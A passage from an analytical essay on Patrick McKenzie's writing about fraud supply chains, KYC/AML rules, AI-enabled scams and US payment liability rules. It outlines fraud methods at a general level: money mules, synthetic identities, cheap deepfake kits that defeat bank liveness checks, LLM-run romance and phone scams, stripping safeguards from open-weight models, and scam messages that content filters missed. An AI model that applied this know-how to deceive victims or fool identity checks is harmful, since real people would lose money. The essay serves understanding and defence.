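# Patrick McKenzie on AI-enabled fraud, identity checks and the financial system

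## How McKenzie explains fraud and identity checks

Patrick McKenzie, known online as patio11, writes about how payments and banking work in practice. He built four software companies, spent several years at the payments company Stripe and still advises it. He publishes a newsletter, Bits about Money, and hosts a podcast, Complex Systems. Stripe does not necessarily endorse what he says in either, but his tie to the company is relevant because a payments company loses money both when a thief gets through and when an honest buyer gives up at the checkout. McKenzie considers both losses when he explains fraud.

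Much of McKenzie's writing concerns two legal duties that governments place on banks and similar firms. Know Your Customer (KYC) rules require them to establish and record who their customers are. Anti-money laundering (AML) rules require them to watch for and report attempts to hide where criminal money came from. McKenzie thinks the amount that gets past these controls, or past company fraud departments, is a poor measure of how well they work, though people tend to judge them by it. His reasons begin with who commits fraud.

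### Fraud as a business

In *The fraud supply chain*, McKenzie says that professionals do most of the work of fraud, and that they have HR departments, certifications and headhunters much as the finance industry does. He grants that the fraudsters people usually imagine, impulsive individuals or a few friends with a scheme, also exist. The fraud supply chain is the set of specialists, accounts, identities and services that fraud operations buy from or share with one another.

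His main example is the stolen credit card. One group compiles lists of email addresses, and another sells software that gets junk mail past filters. Somebody uses both to break into the computers of small firms. The intruders who exposed tens of millions of payment cards at the US retailer Target got in through a heating and cooling contractor, where someone had clicked on a link in an email. The people who steal card numbers ("carders") often sell them to people who turn them into money ("cashers"). They divide the work partly because they specialise and partly because of the risk, since a casher who has stolen goods delivered to his home leaves an address behind.

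One way cashers get round that problem is to open a shop on a legitimate online marketplace and take orders from real customers. They then buy each item elsewhere with a stolen card and have it sent straight to the customer. The customer is happy, and the casher looks like an ordinary reseller to the marketplace.

To collect its proceeds, an operation may hire a money mule, a person who passes on criminal money through their own verified account. Many mules answer advertisements for home-based clerical work and keep a commission of perhaps 10%. They pass identity checks easily because they use their real identities. Companies can serve the same purpose, and McKenzie suspects that banks watch business accounts less closely than personal ones. When he was closing a company in Japan, his wife saw an advertisement offering about $1,000 for companies like his, including their bank accounts, and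 he had to explain to her that the buyers were criminals.

So even a perfect identity check would not stop part of the trade. McKenzie returned to the theme in 2026 in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, where he compared fraud to bread because professionals produce most of both and amateurs very little. Fraud operations share incorporation agents, mail services, accountants and lawyers, and they shop for identities. He relays a case from the academic Jetson Leder-Luis about companies that billed the US Medicare programme for ambulance rides to dialysis. Once they ran out of patients who could plausibly need an ambulance, they bribed others to take part, first with doughnuts and then with cash.

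The individual cases show that the supply chain exists, but McKenzie's claim that professionals do *most* fraud is harder to check. He offers no count, and he says the industry's knowledge is mostly unpublished and passes from one employee to the next. The claim is informed testimony from someone who worked close to the problem. Its practical consequence does not depend on the exact share. A fraud business stops doing what no longer pays, so a defence can succeed by raising its costs, even if a determined fraudster could still beat it.

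### The optimal amount of fraud

Defences against fraud also have drawbacks, which are the subject of McKenzie's best-known argument. *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* considers a thief who uses a stolen card number to buy something from a business. Banks and payment processors usually pass the loss down to the merchant, who therefore has a strong reason to prevent fraud. The merchant could stop this fraud completely by, for instance, insisting on shaking every customer's hand. That would defeat criminal gangs overseas, but it would also turn away every honest customer who lives too far away to visit.

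Ordinary checks have the same defect in a milder form. An online shop can ask for a billing address to test whether the buyer is the cardholder, but nearly every extra field on a checkout form loses some sales. Requiring accounts lets a shop see which buyers have a good history, while allowing guest purchases increases both sales and fraud. McKenzie imagines a new Director of Fraud choosing a target for fraud losses. Aiming for zero would be as silly as a marketing director aiming to spend nothing on marketing. The sensible course is to loosen the checks until loosening them further would lose more to fraud than it would earn from honest buyers.

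That point depends on the profit margin. In a made-up example, a shop relaxes a check and gains 100 extra orders of $100 each, five of them fraudulent. If it sells software at a 90% margin, each honest order earns $90 and each fraudulent one costs the $10 spent supplying it, so the shop gains $8,500 (95 × $90 less 5 × $10). If it sells games consoles at a 4% margin, each honest order earns $4 and each stolen console costs $96, so the shop loses $100 (95 × $4 less 5 × $96).

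In general, let *m* be the profit margin and *f* the fraudulent share of the extra orders gained by relaxing a check. Each extra dollar of sales then brings in (1 − *f*)*m* − *f*(1 − *m*), which simplifies to *m* − *f*, so relaxing the check pays as long as *f* is below *m*. This is why McKenzie can say that sellers of software or streaming would tolerate fraud among these extra orders on a scale unknown in the most corrupt places on earth, while a seller of Apple hardware may hold every first order until it has spoken to the buyer.

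Real firms would stop well short of that limit. The example leaves out the fee a merchant pays on each disputed payment and the cost of the staff who handle it. It also treats *f* as fixed, which fits poorly with McKenzie's premise that fraud is a business whose members trade information. They will hear about a shop that has relaxed its checks, and five bad orders in a hundred may soon become fifteen. McKenzie says elsewhere that attackers watch defenders for signals. His argument holds up, but a firm has to keep measuring the right amount of fraud.

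In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie traces his essay's title to Dan Davies, whose earlier book *Lying for Money* treats the amount of fraud as the result of a decision about how much to check. Checking is expensive and trust is productive, so the best amount of fraud is unlikely to be zero. McKenzie published his version in September 2022 and calls it his most quoted line.

McKenzie extends this argument to taxes and welfare benefits, where it needs more support. During the pandemic the US government paid out emergency loans and unemployment benefits with few checks. He defends that decision, arguing that if verifying identities takes twelve weeks and people need the money in the first, the government has to accept some theft to pay them on time. But a government can't weigh fraud against a profit margin as a shop can. Someone must decide how much it matters that eligible people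 are paid on time, and people will disagree about that. The argument also runs into difficulty when the firm that chooses the checks does not bear the loss. McKenzie concedes this for identity theft, where a company can take risks with other people's money, and he sees room for regulation there.

### What identity checks are for

The KYC essay in Bits about Money opens with the example of a large country that wants fewer road deaths and has linked them to speeding. It could enforce one strict limit everywhere, but that would slow freight on empty rural roads while saving few lives, and the cities run their own police. So to prevent deaths, the government writes rules that lower speeds on average, without trying to control every driver. McKenzie calls this "stochastic management", meaning that the authorities treat a harm as a statistical quantity to reduce.

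McKenzie takes a similarly statistical view of know-your-customer (KYC) and anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. In his account, governments use them to reduce crime and terrorism at the margin by making banks learn about their customers and manage them statistically. Any one bank will miss a good deal of crime, but most serious criminal activity should involve at least one institution that notices it.

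This is why the main US statute, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, mostly requires a bank to write down a programme and follow it, rather than to carry out particular checks. The programme must be "risk-based", a deliberately vague term which in practice means more scrutiny for riskier customers and larger sums. McKenzie recalls a podcast on which a short seller could not believe that any bank had let the crypto exchange FTX through its checks. The other guest kept answering that regulators care far more about whether the programme is adequate than about any single client. Vague rules work because the same compliance officers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, and an officer who loses a regulator's trust will not work in the industry again, even without a hearing.

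The most specific US demand is that a bank collect four facts about a person: a name, a date of birth, a residential address and an identifying number. The bank must verify identity too, but its own written policy settles how. Companies go through KYC as well, and the bank has to follow the chain of owners until it reaches human beings. (McKenzie's heading for that passage refers to "artificial intelligences", which is a joke about corporations and has nothing to do with AI.)

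McKenzie says that when a bank clerk insists on a driving licence, this is often a business decision. People without one are more likely to be poor, undocumented or avoiding child support, and a bank expects to lose money on them. A policy that demands the licence is easy to justify to a regulator, and it lets staff tell applicants that the government leaves them no choice. A bank that wanted these customers could write a few pages on other ways to prove identity, and some do. McKenzie is a small investor in one company of this kind, Seis, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States.

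McKenzie's best evidence comes from online account opening. Many people believed that KYC ruled it out, although banks had issued credit cards by post for decades. In 2016 a Stripe service began helping foreign entrepreneurs open US accounts without visiting a branch, through a bank whose policies allowed it. During the pandemic, many other banks found that they could do the same with no material change in the regulations, which suggests that the regulations were not what had stopped them. But McKenzie himself says the real rule is whatever a regulator will accept, and regulators may have become more accepting in 2020. He does partly blame regulators, for talking about access to banking while putting KYC first.

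### The use of a recorded lie

The questions on a bank's forms are useful mainly because they make criminals lie in writing. Anyone committing a crime of any size eventually needs a bank account and cannot get one by telling the truth. A few drug dealers do give their occupation as drug dealer, according to McKenzie, but a sensible one lies. Lying to a bank can be a serious crime in itself, and the bank keeps the false answer on file for years.

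Prosecutors can show that a fraudster lied on a form by producing the form, which is easier than reconstructing a complicated fraud and proving what he intended. Each later transfer may support a further charge of wire fraud, and a defendant facing many such charges has good reason to plead guilty. McKenzie notes that federal indictments often contain two pages on the underlying crime and ten on the movement of the money. In Complex Systems' *True Crime, Banking Edition*, he adds that the government can seize money that passed through an account opened with a lie, often more easily than it can convict the owner of the original offence. He worries about gamesmanship by prosecutors and doubts that the seizures serve society as well as they serve the agencies that keep the proceeds.

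Anti-money-laundering (AML) checks apply the same logic after an account is opened. *Money laundering and AML compliance* describes the three traditional stages of laundering. The criminal places cash in the financial system, moves it through several accounts to make it hard to trace (layering), and then buys something respectable, such as a block of flats. Banks run software that flags unusual transactions. An analyst reviews each alert and, in a small minority of cases, writes a suspicious activity report of two to four pages for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. McKenzie puts the false alarm rate above 99%.

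Most suspicious activity reports are, in McKenzie's phrase, "write-once read-never". They sit in a database until an investigator searches for the name of someone already under suspicion. Cash transactions above $10,000 trigger a separate report, and anyone who splits a deposit to avoid it commits a crime, even if the money is legal. This rule gives prosecutors another simple charge, but it also catches people who didn't know that splitting deposits was a crime. An ordinary customer who attracts two suspicious activity reports may well lose the account.

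### Does the system work?

McKenzie's boldest claim is that KYC and AML can help control crime even if they don't achieve their stated aims. Their record on those aims is poor. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind that estimate, which are that authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), a newer survey of estimates, gives a range of 0.1% to 1.1%, but it draws partly on Pol's earlier work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

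McKenzie never said that the rules catch much money, so none of this refutes him. But he needs other evidence that they help, and he suggests looking at the prosecution of criminals and the amount of crime.

The evidence on prosecution favours him. The IRS (2026) reported that its criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against Bank Secrecy Act filings in fiscal year 2025, running more than 3.9 million searches. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports that at least one filing concerned the main subject in 88.6% of the investigations they opened. Yet only 11.7% of cases began with a filing, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. This closely matches the pattern McKenzie describes, in which suspicion comes first and the records come out afterwards. Most investigations can use a report even if most reports go unused,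 so the IRS figures are also consistent with a 2018 banking-industry study, cited in American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, in which only 4% of suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up.

These numbers come from an agency with an interest in showing that the filings are valuable, and they count searches, so they do not measure how many cases would have failed without the records. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research more widely and also concluded that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarizes this help as extra detail and corroboration in cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums.

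The evidence is much less favorable on whether AML rules reduce crime. Nazzari and Reuter found no sign that laundering is declining or has become harder or more expensive. Fracassi and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the schedule on which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets AML standards, inspects each country about once a decade. The FATF fixes the order well in advance, and countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years around an inspection, so the timing works rather like an experiment. The researchers matched each inspected country with five similar ones not under inspection and compared what happened next. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change within four years.

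This result fits poorly with McKenzie's claim. He expects the rules to affect crime without achieving much at their official task, but the study found that more laundering was detected, with no visible effect on crime. The researchers caution that this does not prove the rules useless. Better policing can uncover more crime while deterring some of it, so the two changes can cancel out in the statistics. The data are also noisy, criminals may move to a laxer country, and four years may be too short to see an effect. These are fair points, but they don't provide support for McKenzie's claim about crime levels.

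Regulating programmes instead of results also has a weakness. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the bank left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over ten years, even though its AML programme looked adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed directing programmes towards effectiveness and away from "mere technical compliance". But the same proposal would let regulators act against a bank with a properly established programme only over the most serious failures, so the written programme would still matter a great deal.

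McKenzie wants society to look harder at what AML achieves, and he finds the case that it costs far more than it is worth "very persuasive". He explains how the rules *could* do some good, and that claim is nearly impossible to disprove because it could be true however much illicit money they missed. A firmer claim would be that recorded lies and bank reports lead to convictions that prosecutors could not otherwise get, or could get only at much greater expense. That would be wrong if comparable cases with and without such evidence ended in guilty pleas equally often and took equally long. The claim that the rules reduce crime would be wrong if longer and more precise studies that also followed criminals across borders still found no reduction after countries tightened their rules. US agencies are poorly placed to test either claim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal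 government for Congress, found that the agencies fighting illicit finance have no overarching joint goal and do not collect or assess the information that would show whether their work succeeds.

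## What generative AI changes for people who commit fraud

Much of the cost of running an elaborate con is labour. Somebody must research the victim, write the messages and keep a false story consistent for weeks. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can now do much of this work. McKenzie discusses the consequences most fully in a summer 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. His guest is a senior software engineer who helps handle security reports for the programming language Rust.

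### Cheaper cons

In an essay published on 17 June 2026, Goregaokar argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lower the cost of sophisticated cons that were always possible. He gives an example that his programmer friends admit they would fall for. A programmer hears from a plausible company about an interesting job, goes through several interviews and doesn't get it. Months later he discovers that he gave away his email login during the process. People reset their other passwords by email, so whoever controls that account may be able to get into his bank account.

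Goregaokar acknowledges that none of this requires AI. Criminals could always invent a company, stage interviews and read a stranger's correspondence, but the expense made sense only when the payoff was large. He mentions a wealthy woman who gave a courier $50,000 in a shoebox after what he presumes was a series of ordinary phone calls. He claims that criminals will now put the same effort into much smaller payoffs.

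McKenzie says thieves have usually sold stolen email logins quickly, or taken what they could at once, because the logins soon stop working. With cheap AI labour, they could instead read years of old messages, learn where the owner banks and wait until he sells a house. McKenzie says that until now mainly intelligence agencies have gone to such trouble, and mainly against each other. An intruder could also write to the owner's contacts in his name for months. McKenzie imagines an attack that spreads from his own email to someone who maintains widely used software, and from that software into a bank. He describes this as something criminals could do, and gives no example of them doing it.

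McKenzie says that imitating a particular person's voice may be difficult without thirty minutes or more of recordings. That protects most chief executives, but not a man with over a hundred podcast episodes online. Faking a generic voice, such as that of a man in his forties with a New England accent, is "absolutely trivial" and costs pennies, he says. A generic voice is often enough, because the employee who takes the call may barely know the boss. McKenzie gives no source for the thirty-minute figure and says the technology is changing rapidly, so the figure is a rough estimate that may not last.

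Both men had recent examples. Somebody posing as a Bloomberg reporter praised an article of McKenzie's and tried to get him onto a video call, where he expected to be asked to install something harmful. Within days of Goregaokar's essay, fake recruiters approached at least five prominent members of the Rust community. One of the members gave the recruiter's "coding exercise" to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which identified it as malware. These attacks fit the thesis, but neither man shows that the attackers used AI.

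The Hong Kong case of 2024 is better evidence. An employee sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with people who looked like senior colleagues. They were deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person or pass for one. Goregaokar cites the case but is "a little skeptical" of how well faked calls work now. A single theft proves that the method can succeed, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does.

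### Inside the scam compounds

Better evidence on costs comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. These operations spend weeks building an emotional bond with a victim by text, then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust. They followed scripts and communicated by text, which is the kind of work an LLM does well.

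The researchers asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. But none described a scam, or even a trust-building stage, that was fully automated. The main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than model access. Senior staff also kept the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, for themselves.

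This supports half of Goregaokar's thesis. By 2025 AI had made each worker more productive, at least in this branch of fraud, but had not yet made the worker unnecessary. McKenzie's remark that criminals "have, like much of capitalism, underinvested in LLMs" over the past year is about right if he means full automation, but wrong if he means everyday use.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could build trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an LLM. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, and the volunteers reported trusting the LLM more.

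The percentages represent about ten and four people respectively. The volunteers were connected to one university, had agreed to chat with strangers and had no money at stake. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The human partners also recommended a different app from the LLM's and gave a different excuse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LLMs can keep up the pretence for a week, but weak evidence that they are better than professional con artists.

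Fraudsters also seem able to automate spoken conversation. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues with ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a telephone line. ViKing got people to disclose sensitive information at what the 2026 paper calls "substantial rates".

### McKenzie's forecasts

McKenzie says that in early 2026 being a "rich tech professional" was enough to justify some individual attention from criminals. He predicts that in "six to 12 months" being able to buy a $500 gift card will be enough.

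McKenzie starts with the viruses that lock random computers and demand $500. If one victim in a thousand pays, each infection earns 50 cents on average, which is profitable because copying a virus costs almost nothing. In general, let *p* be the share of targets who fall for a con, *V* the amount the criminals keep from each victim and *c* the cost of working on one target. The con is profitable when *pV* is greater than *c*, so each victim must yield more than *c*/*p*. Suppose a tailored con works on one target in 50. If the labour costs $100 a target, each victim must yield more than $5,000. If software cuts that cost to $5, the threshold falls to $250, and it becomes profitable to tailor a con to someone with only $500 to lose.

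The numbers are invented, but they show that the forecast depends on *c* falling a long way without *p* falling too, and *p* may well fall once people have encountered a few of these cons. The forecast also depends on fraudsters having a cheap way to collect $500, because *V* is what remains after money mules and other suppliers have taken their share.

The conversation took place after mid-June 2026, so the window for McKenzie's prediction runs from around December 2026 to the summer of 2027. It is too early to call him wrong, and the evidence so far is thin. Poldrack (2026), in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, describes flattering emails he received in October from someone posing as the bestselling writer David Epstein. The emails discussed Poldrack's statistics book, answered his points one by one and always ended with a friendly question. Epstein's office told him that many other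 authors had received similar messages. Poldrack concluded that an LLM was running the campaign, though the evidence would look much the same if a person had used an LLM to write the emails. Scammers are evidently giving personal attention to people whose main appeal as targets is having written a book, but Poldrack's account doesn't establish that a $500 gain would cover the cost of that attention.

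The scam compounds give a reason to doubt McKenzie's claim. Their workers drop people with little money early, because building trust takes so much labour. If McKenzie is right, the operators should stop dropping those people as the work takes less labour. At the time of the 2025 interviews, workers were still dropping them early.

McKenzie also expects criminals to have the leading capabilities of mid-2026 within a few months, through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He estimates that these models are "three to six months or so" behind the best ones. People can remove the safeguards built into open-weight models.

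McKenzie's timing has held up well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind proprietary ones by finding the first day on which a public proprietary model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. However, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. If private tests are the better measure, McKenzie's range is too short.

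For fraud, though, the exact lag may hardly matter. Goregaokar says in the same conversation that scams don't need the best models and that older capabilities are fine. The volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment talked mainly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well behind the leading models by 2026. The criminals didn't wait for open-weight models either, since the compound workers used ChatGPT. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters and none flagged anything, probably because each message looks like ordinary kindness. McKenzie's concern about missing safeguards applies better to hacking, his own example, where a model can more easily recognise a harmful request.

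### Fooling an identity check

Scammers need somewhere to receive the money they steal, which McKenzie regards as one of their main constraints. Banks make it hard to receive stolen money without giving a name, so criminals often turn to gift cards and cryptocurrency. An account that passes a bank's KYC checks is therefore valuable to them, and generative AI offers a new way to get one. McKenzie has said very little about this. The conversation with Goregaokar covers faked calls to victims and colleagues, but not faked applicants, and a search for his posts on X about deepfakes or identity checks found none.

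Fraudsters have to fake both the personal details that a bank must collect and the evidence that those details belong to the applicant. A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and made-up data, such as a genuine identifying number with a false name. Because part of it is real, it may match existing records well enough to pass. When the bank verifies the applicant online, it may ask for a picture of an identity document and a live video of the applicant's face. Generative AI can produce both, so a fraudster no longer needs a real person to supply the face for an invented identity.

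The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) calls deepfakes a "material threat" to digital identity systems and says their use against remote checks creates risks for any institution that relies on those checks. According to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*, criminals can buy what they need to defeat a bank's live check for less than $300. TD Bank's head of adversarial intelligence told the newspaper that the threat is "not hype". The low price suggests that faking a live face is no longer a rare skill, and a bank that treats the video as conclusive is taking a growing risk. The price is not evidence of how often the kits work, or of how long an account lasts once the bank begins to watch its transactions.

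### Real people with real documents

Fraudsters can also buy the use of real identities instead of faking them. In his essay on fraud investigation, McKenzie describes a "thriving market in identities", which exists because fraudsters don't want their own names on documents that may become evidence, and because many of them have already ruined those names. He observes that someone willing to risk a federal indictment for $200 is unlikely to be an expert in secrecy, so recruiters advertise in open Facebook groups and Reddit threads. In Minnesota, operators of childcare centres recruited parents with cash or with no-show jobs at companies that barely existed. The jobs served as bribes and also produced the payslips that the parents needed to qualify for the subsidy.

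Money mules lend their bank accounts in a similar way, and some don't understand what they are doing. On the podcast, McKenzie describes how a criminal contacts someone who has already lost money to a scam and poses as the agent investigating the case. The criminal then suggests making up the loss through work from home, which consists of passing on stolen money. Goregaokar adds that criminals break into the accounts of people with little worth stealing, because a verified account is useful in itself.

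A check for a genuine document and a live face cannot catch any of these people, because they are who they say they are. The bank needs to know who will control the account and why, which it cannot learn from a face. A mule may also have opened the account honestly years before anyone offered to pay for its use. If the mule lied on the form, prosecutors can use the lie, but probably against the least important person in the operation.

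Better deepfake detection could therefore push criminals back towards renting real people as mules. At the moment, they may be moving from mules to deepfakes. A mule who takes a 10% commission costs $1,000 for every $10,000 moved, several times the advertised price of a deepfake kit, and can talk to the police. But a mule's account has a history that a newly opened account lacks, so many operations will presumably use both mules and deepfakes.

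### The students who were not there

Fraud against American community colleges combines borrowed identities with AI. In a footnote to the same essay, McKenzie describes a teacher who was scandalised that a third of the class was using AI to write papers. The students were identities a criminal organisation controlled to collect federal money. McKenzie awards himself "one cookie for correctly predicting this", but the search found no earlier statement of the prediction, and readers can't judge how good it was without its date and wording.

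The fraud is well documented. Fortune (2025) reported in June that someone had used a woman's name to get a loan of over $9,000 for study at a California college she had never attended. Chatbots joined online classes and stayed just long enough for the fraudsters to collect the aid, and some professors found that almost none of their students were real. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the US Department of Education had found 150,000 suspect identities on federal aid forms and $90 million in payments to ineligible students.

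Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026) traces the attacks on California's colleges to the pandemic, when aid money and online teaching both expanded. AI later made it cheaper to keep a fake student enrolled. Completed coursework used to be reasonable evidence that a student was real, because writing a term's worth of it for a stolen identity would have reduced the profit. Most of the state's colleges now screen applicants with AI software and have caught many fakes, but some impostors still last a whole semester.

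### How much of the growth is due to AI

Americans are reporting more fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year. It labels 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that this was the label's first year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

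A rough upper limit on AI's contribution is still possible. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all the losses labeled as AI-related, and there were no such losses in 2024, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The real share could be higher, because the FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and victims who don't suspect AI was used won't report it. It could also be lower, because a scammer who used a chatbot to correct his English might have succeeded without it.

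The longer trend is also evidence against AI being the main cause. Reported losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Losses have since grown more slowly, by 21% to 33% a year, although the last two annual increases were the largest in dollars. The FBI also labels complaints that involve cryptocurrency, and those account for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses in 2025. Some complaints may be labeled for both AI and cryptocurrency, and neither label proves what caused the loss. But the difference in size suggests that new ways to move money have so far helped scammers more than AI's help with deception, which fits McKenzie's view that scammers are held back by the difficulty of moving money.

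The FBI figures do not yet show the shift towards small victims. Losses in the AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that money was lost to investment scams, which tend to be large. Few people tell the FBI when they lose $500, so if McKenzie's forecast comes true, much of the damage may never appear in these statistics.

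## Who pays when a customer is deceived

Someone who loses $500 to a criminal may get all of it back or none of it, depending largely on the payment method. The method also determines which business has to cover the loss, and that business has the strongest reason to prevent the next one. On Complex Systems, McKenzie puts US credit card fraud at tens of billions of dollars a year. He says it doesn't ruin ordinary families because everyone knows in advance who will pay.

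### A stolen card

In *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, McKenzie describes the liability waterfall, the order in which a fraud loss passes from customer to bank to payment processor to merchant. Suppose a thief uses a stolen debit card number to buy an $800 camera online. The cardholder complains to her bank, which refunds her. The bank recovers the $800 from the processor, the company that handles card payments for the shop, and the processor takes it from the shop. The shop has lost the camera and the payment. If the shop has closed or run out of money, the processor bears the loss.

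The industry calls this reversal a chargeback. By McKenzie's count, US banks handle more than 100 million customer complaints a year, compared with roughly 5 million criminal cases in the courts. A bank employee typically decides a complaint after about three minutes. McKenzie is still annoyed that a software company lost a dispute despite producing a written statement in its favour from the customer's chief executive.

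Merchants put up with chargebacks because customers who can get their money back are willing to type a card number into a website they have never used before. In *The magic spell that makes banks give you your money back*, a podcast reading of the essay with added comments, McKenzie says a chargeback costs the merchant perhaps $15 on top of the refund. A business with too many chargebacks can also lose the ability to take cards, perhaps for good. This gives merchants a reason to check their buyers and processors a reason to check their merchants.

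A legal duty underlies these contracts. Regulation E, which dates from 1979, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. The bank must investigate a complaint promptly, and McKenzie stresses that it must refund the customer unless it can produce evidence against the claim. In his twenties he ghostwrote letters for strangers in trouble with banks, and several times saw a bank give up and pay. He says he loves the regulation "more than any rational person does". His account of it needs two corrections.

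In the 2026 conversation, McKenzie attributes credit card protections to Regulation E, but credit cards fall mainly under Regulation Z. Regulation E covers accounts holding the consumer's own money, such as current, savings and prepaid accounts, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. As America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* notes, both regulations limit the customer's liability, so the mistake does little to weaken his argument.

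The other correction could cost someone money. McKenzie describes two limits on what a customer can lose, $50 for those who report promptly and $500 for those who don't, with the bank paying the rest. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, sets the $50 limit for customers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it. It also contains a third tier. Once 60 days have passed since the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, a customer who still hasn't reported it has no limit on her liability for later transfers. (McKenzie gives the period as sixty business days, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* specifies calendar days.)

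Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of a customer who learns on 1 January that her debit card is missing but doesn't tell her bank. A thief takes $100 the next day and $600 on 6 January. The bank sends a statement on 30 January, the thief takes another $400 on 10 April, and the customer reports the thefts on 11 April. She may be liable for $900: $50 of the first theft, $450 of the second and all of the third. To hold her liable for the later thefts, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

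Card networks usually promise customers zero liability, so this tier matters most for money that leaves an account in other ways. It could become more important if criminals adopt the long-running email intrusions that McKenzie fears, because an intruder who controls a victim's inbox could hide the bank's statements for months.

### The false call from the bank

Zelle is an instant transfer service built into US banking apps, and customers pay essentially nothing to use it. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services, according to Stempel's reporting for Reuters.

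In McKenzie's example of Zelle fraud, "Susan" calls the victim and says she works for his bank. She tells him that criminals have targeted his account and that he must protect his money by sending it through Zelle to his own phone number. Her accomplices have already persuaded another bank to link that number to an account they control. The money arrives there almost instantly, and they start moving it through other banks, gift cards or cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace.

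Zelle has no liability waterfall. There is no merchant to charge, so a bank that refunds a victim pays with its own money. Zelle originally could not reverse payments, because the banks wanted recipients to be able to spend the money at once. The banks relaxed this in 2023 under pressure from regulators. Card payments earn large fees that help pay for fraud, while Zelle earns very little. McKenzie says banks therefore look for reasons to refuse claims, and that call centre staff try to get customers to admit that they entered the payment themselves.

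This gives the banks poor incentives. The victim's bank could delay a suspicious payment, but it saves little by doing so if the victim bears the loss. The bank that made the theft possible by linking the phone number to the wrong account has even less at stake.

McKenzie estimates that covering fraud on Zelle would cost the banks "on the order of $240 million a year". He doesn't show his working, but the figure equals 0.02% of $1.2 trillion, which is twice the $600 billion that Zelle carried in the first half of 2025. The 0.02% comes from Zelle, and Payment Expert's *Zelle's $1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds* (2026) gives it as a share of transactions, but McKenzie applies it to dollars. That works only if the average fraudulent payment is the same size as the average payment. If it were three times as large, the annual loss would be $720 million.

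The true figure could be higher still, because some victims never report their losses. But the extra cost to the banks would be smaller than the total fraud, since McKenzie says they are already more likely to refund customers when a criminal has taken over an account. His $240 million is best read as a rough guess at the scale.

### Who made the transfer?

Whether Susan's victim has a legal right to a refund depends on whether the transfer was unauthorised. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. Susan's victim was tricked into sending the money himself, which makes the fraud an authorised payment scam.

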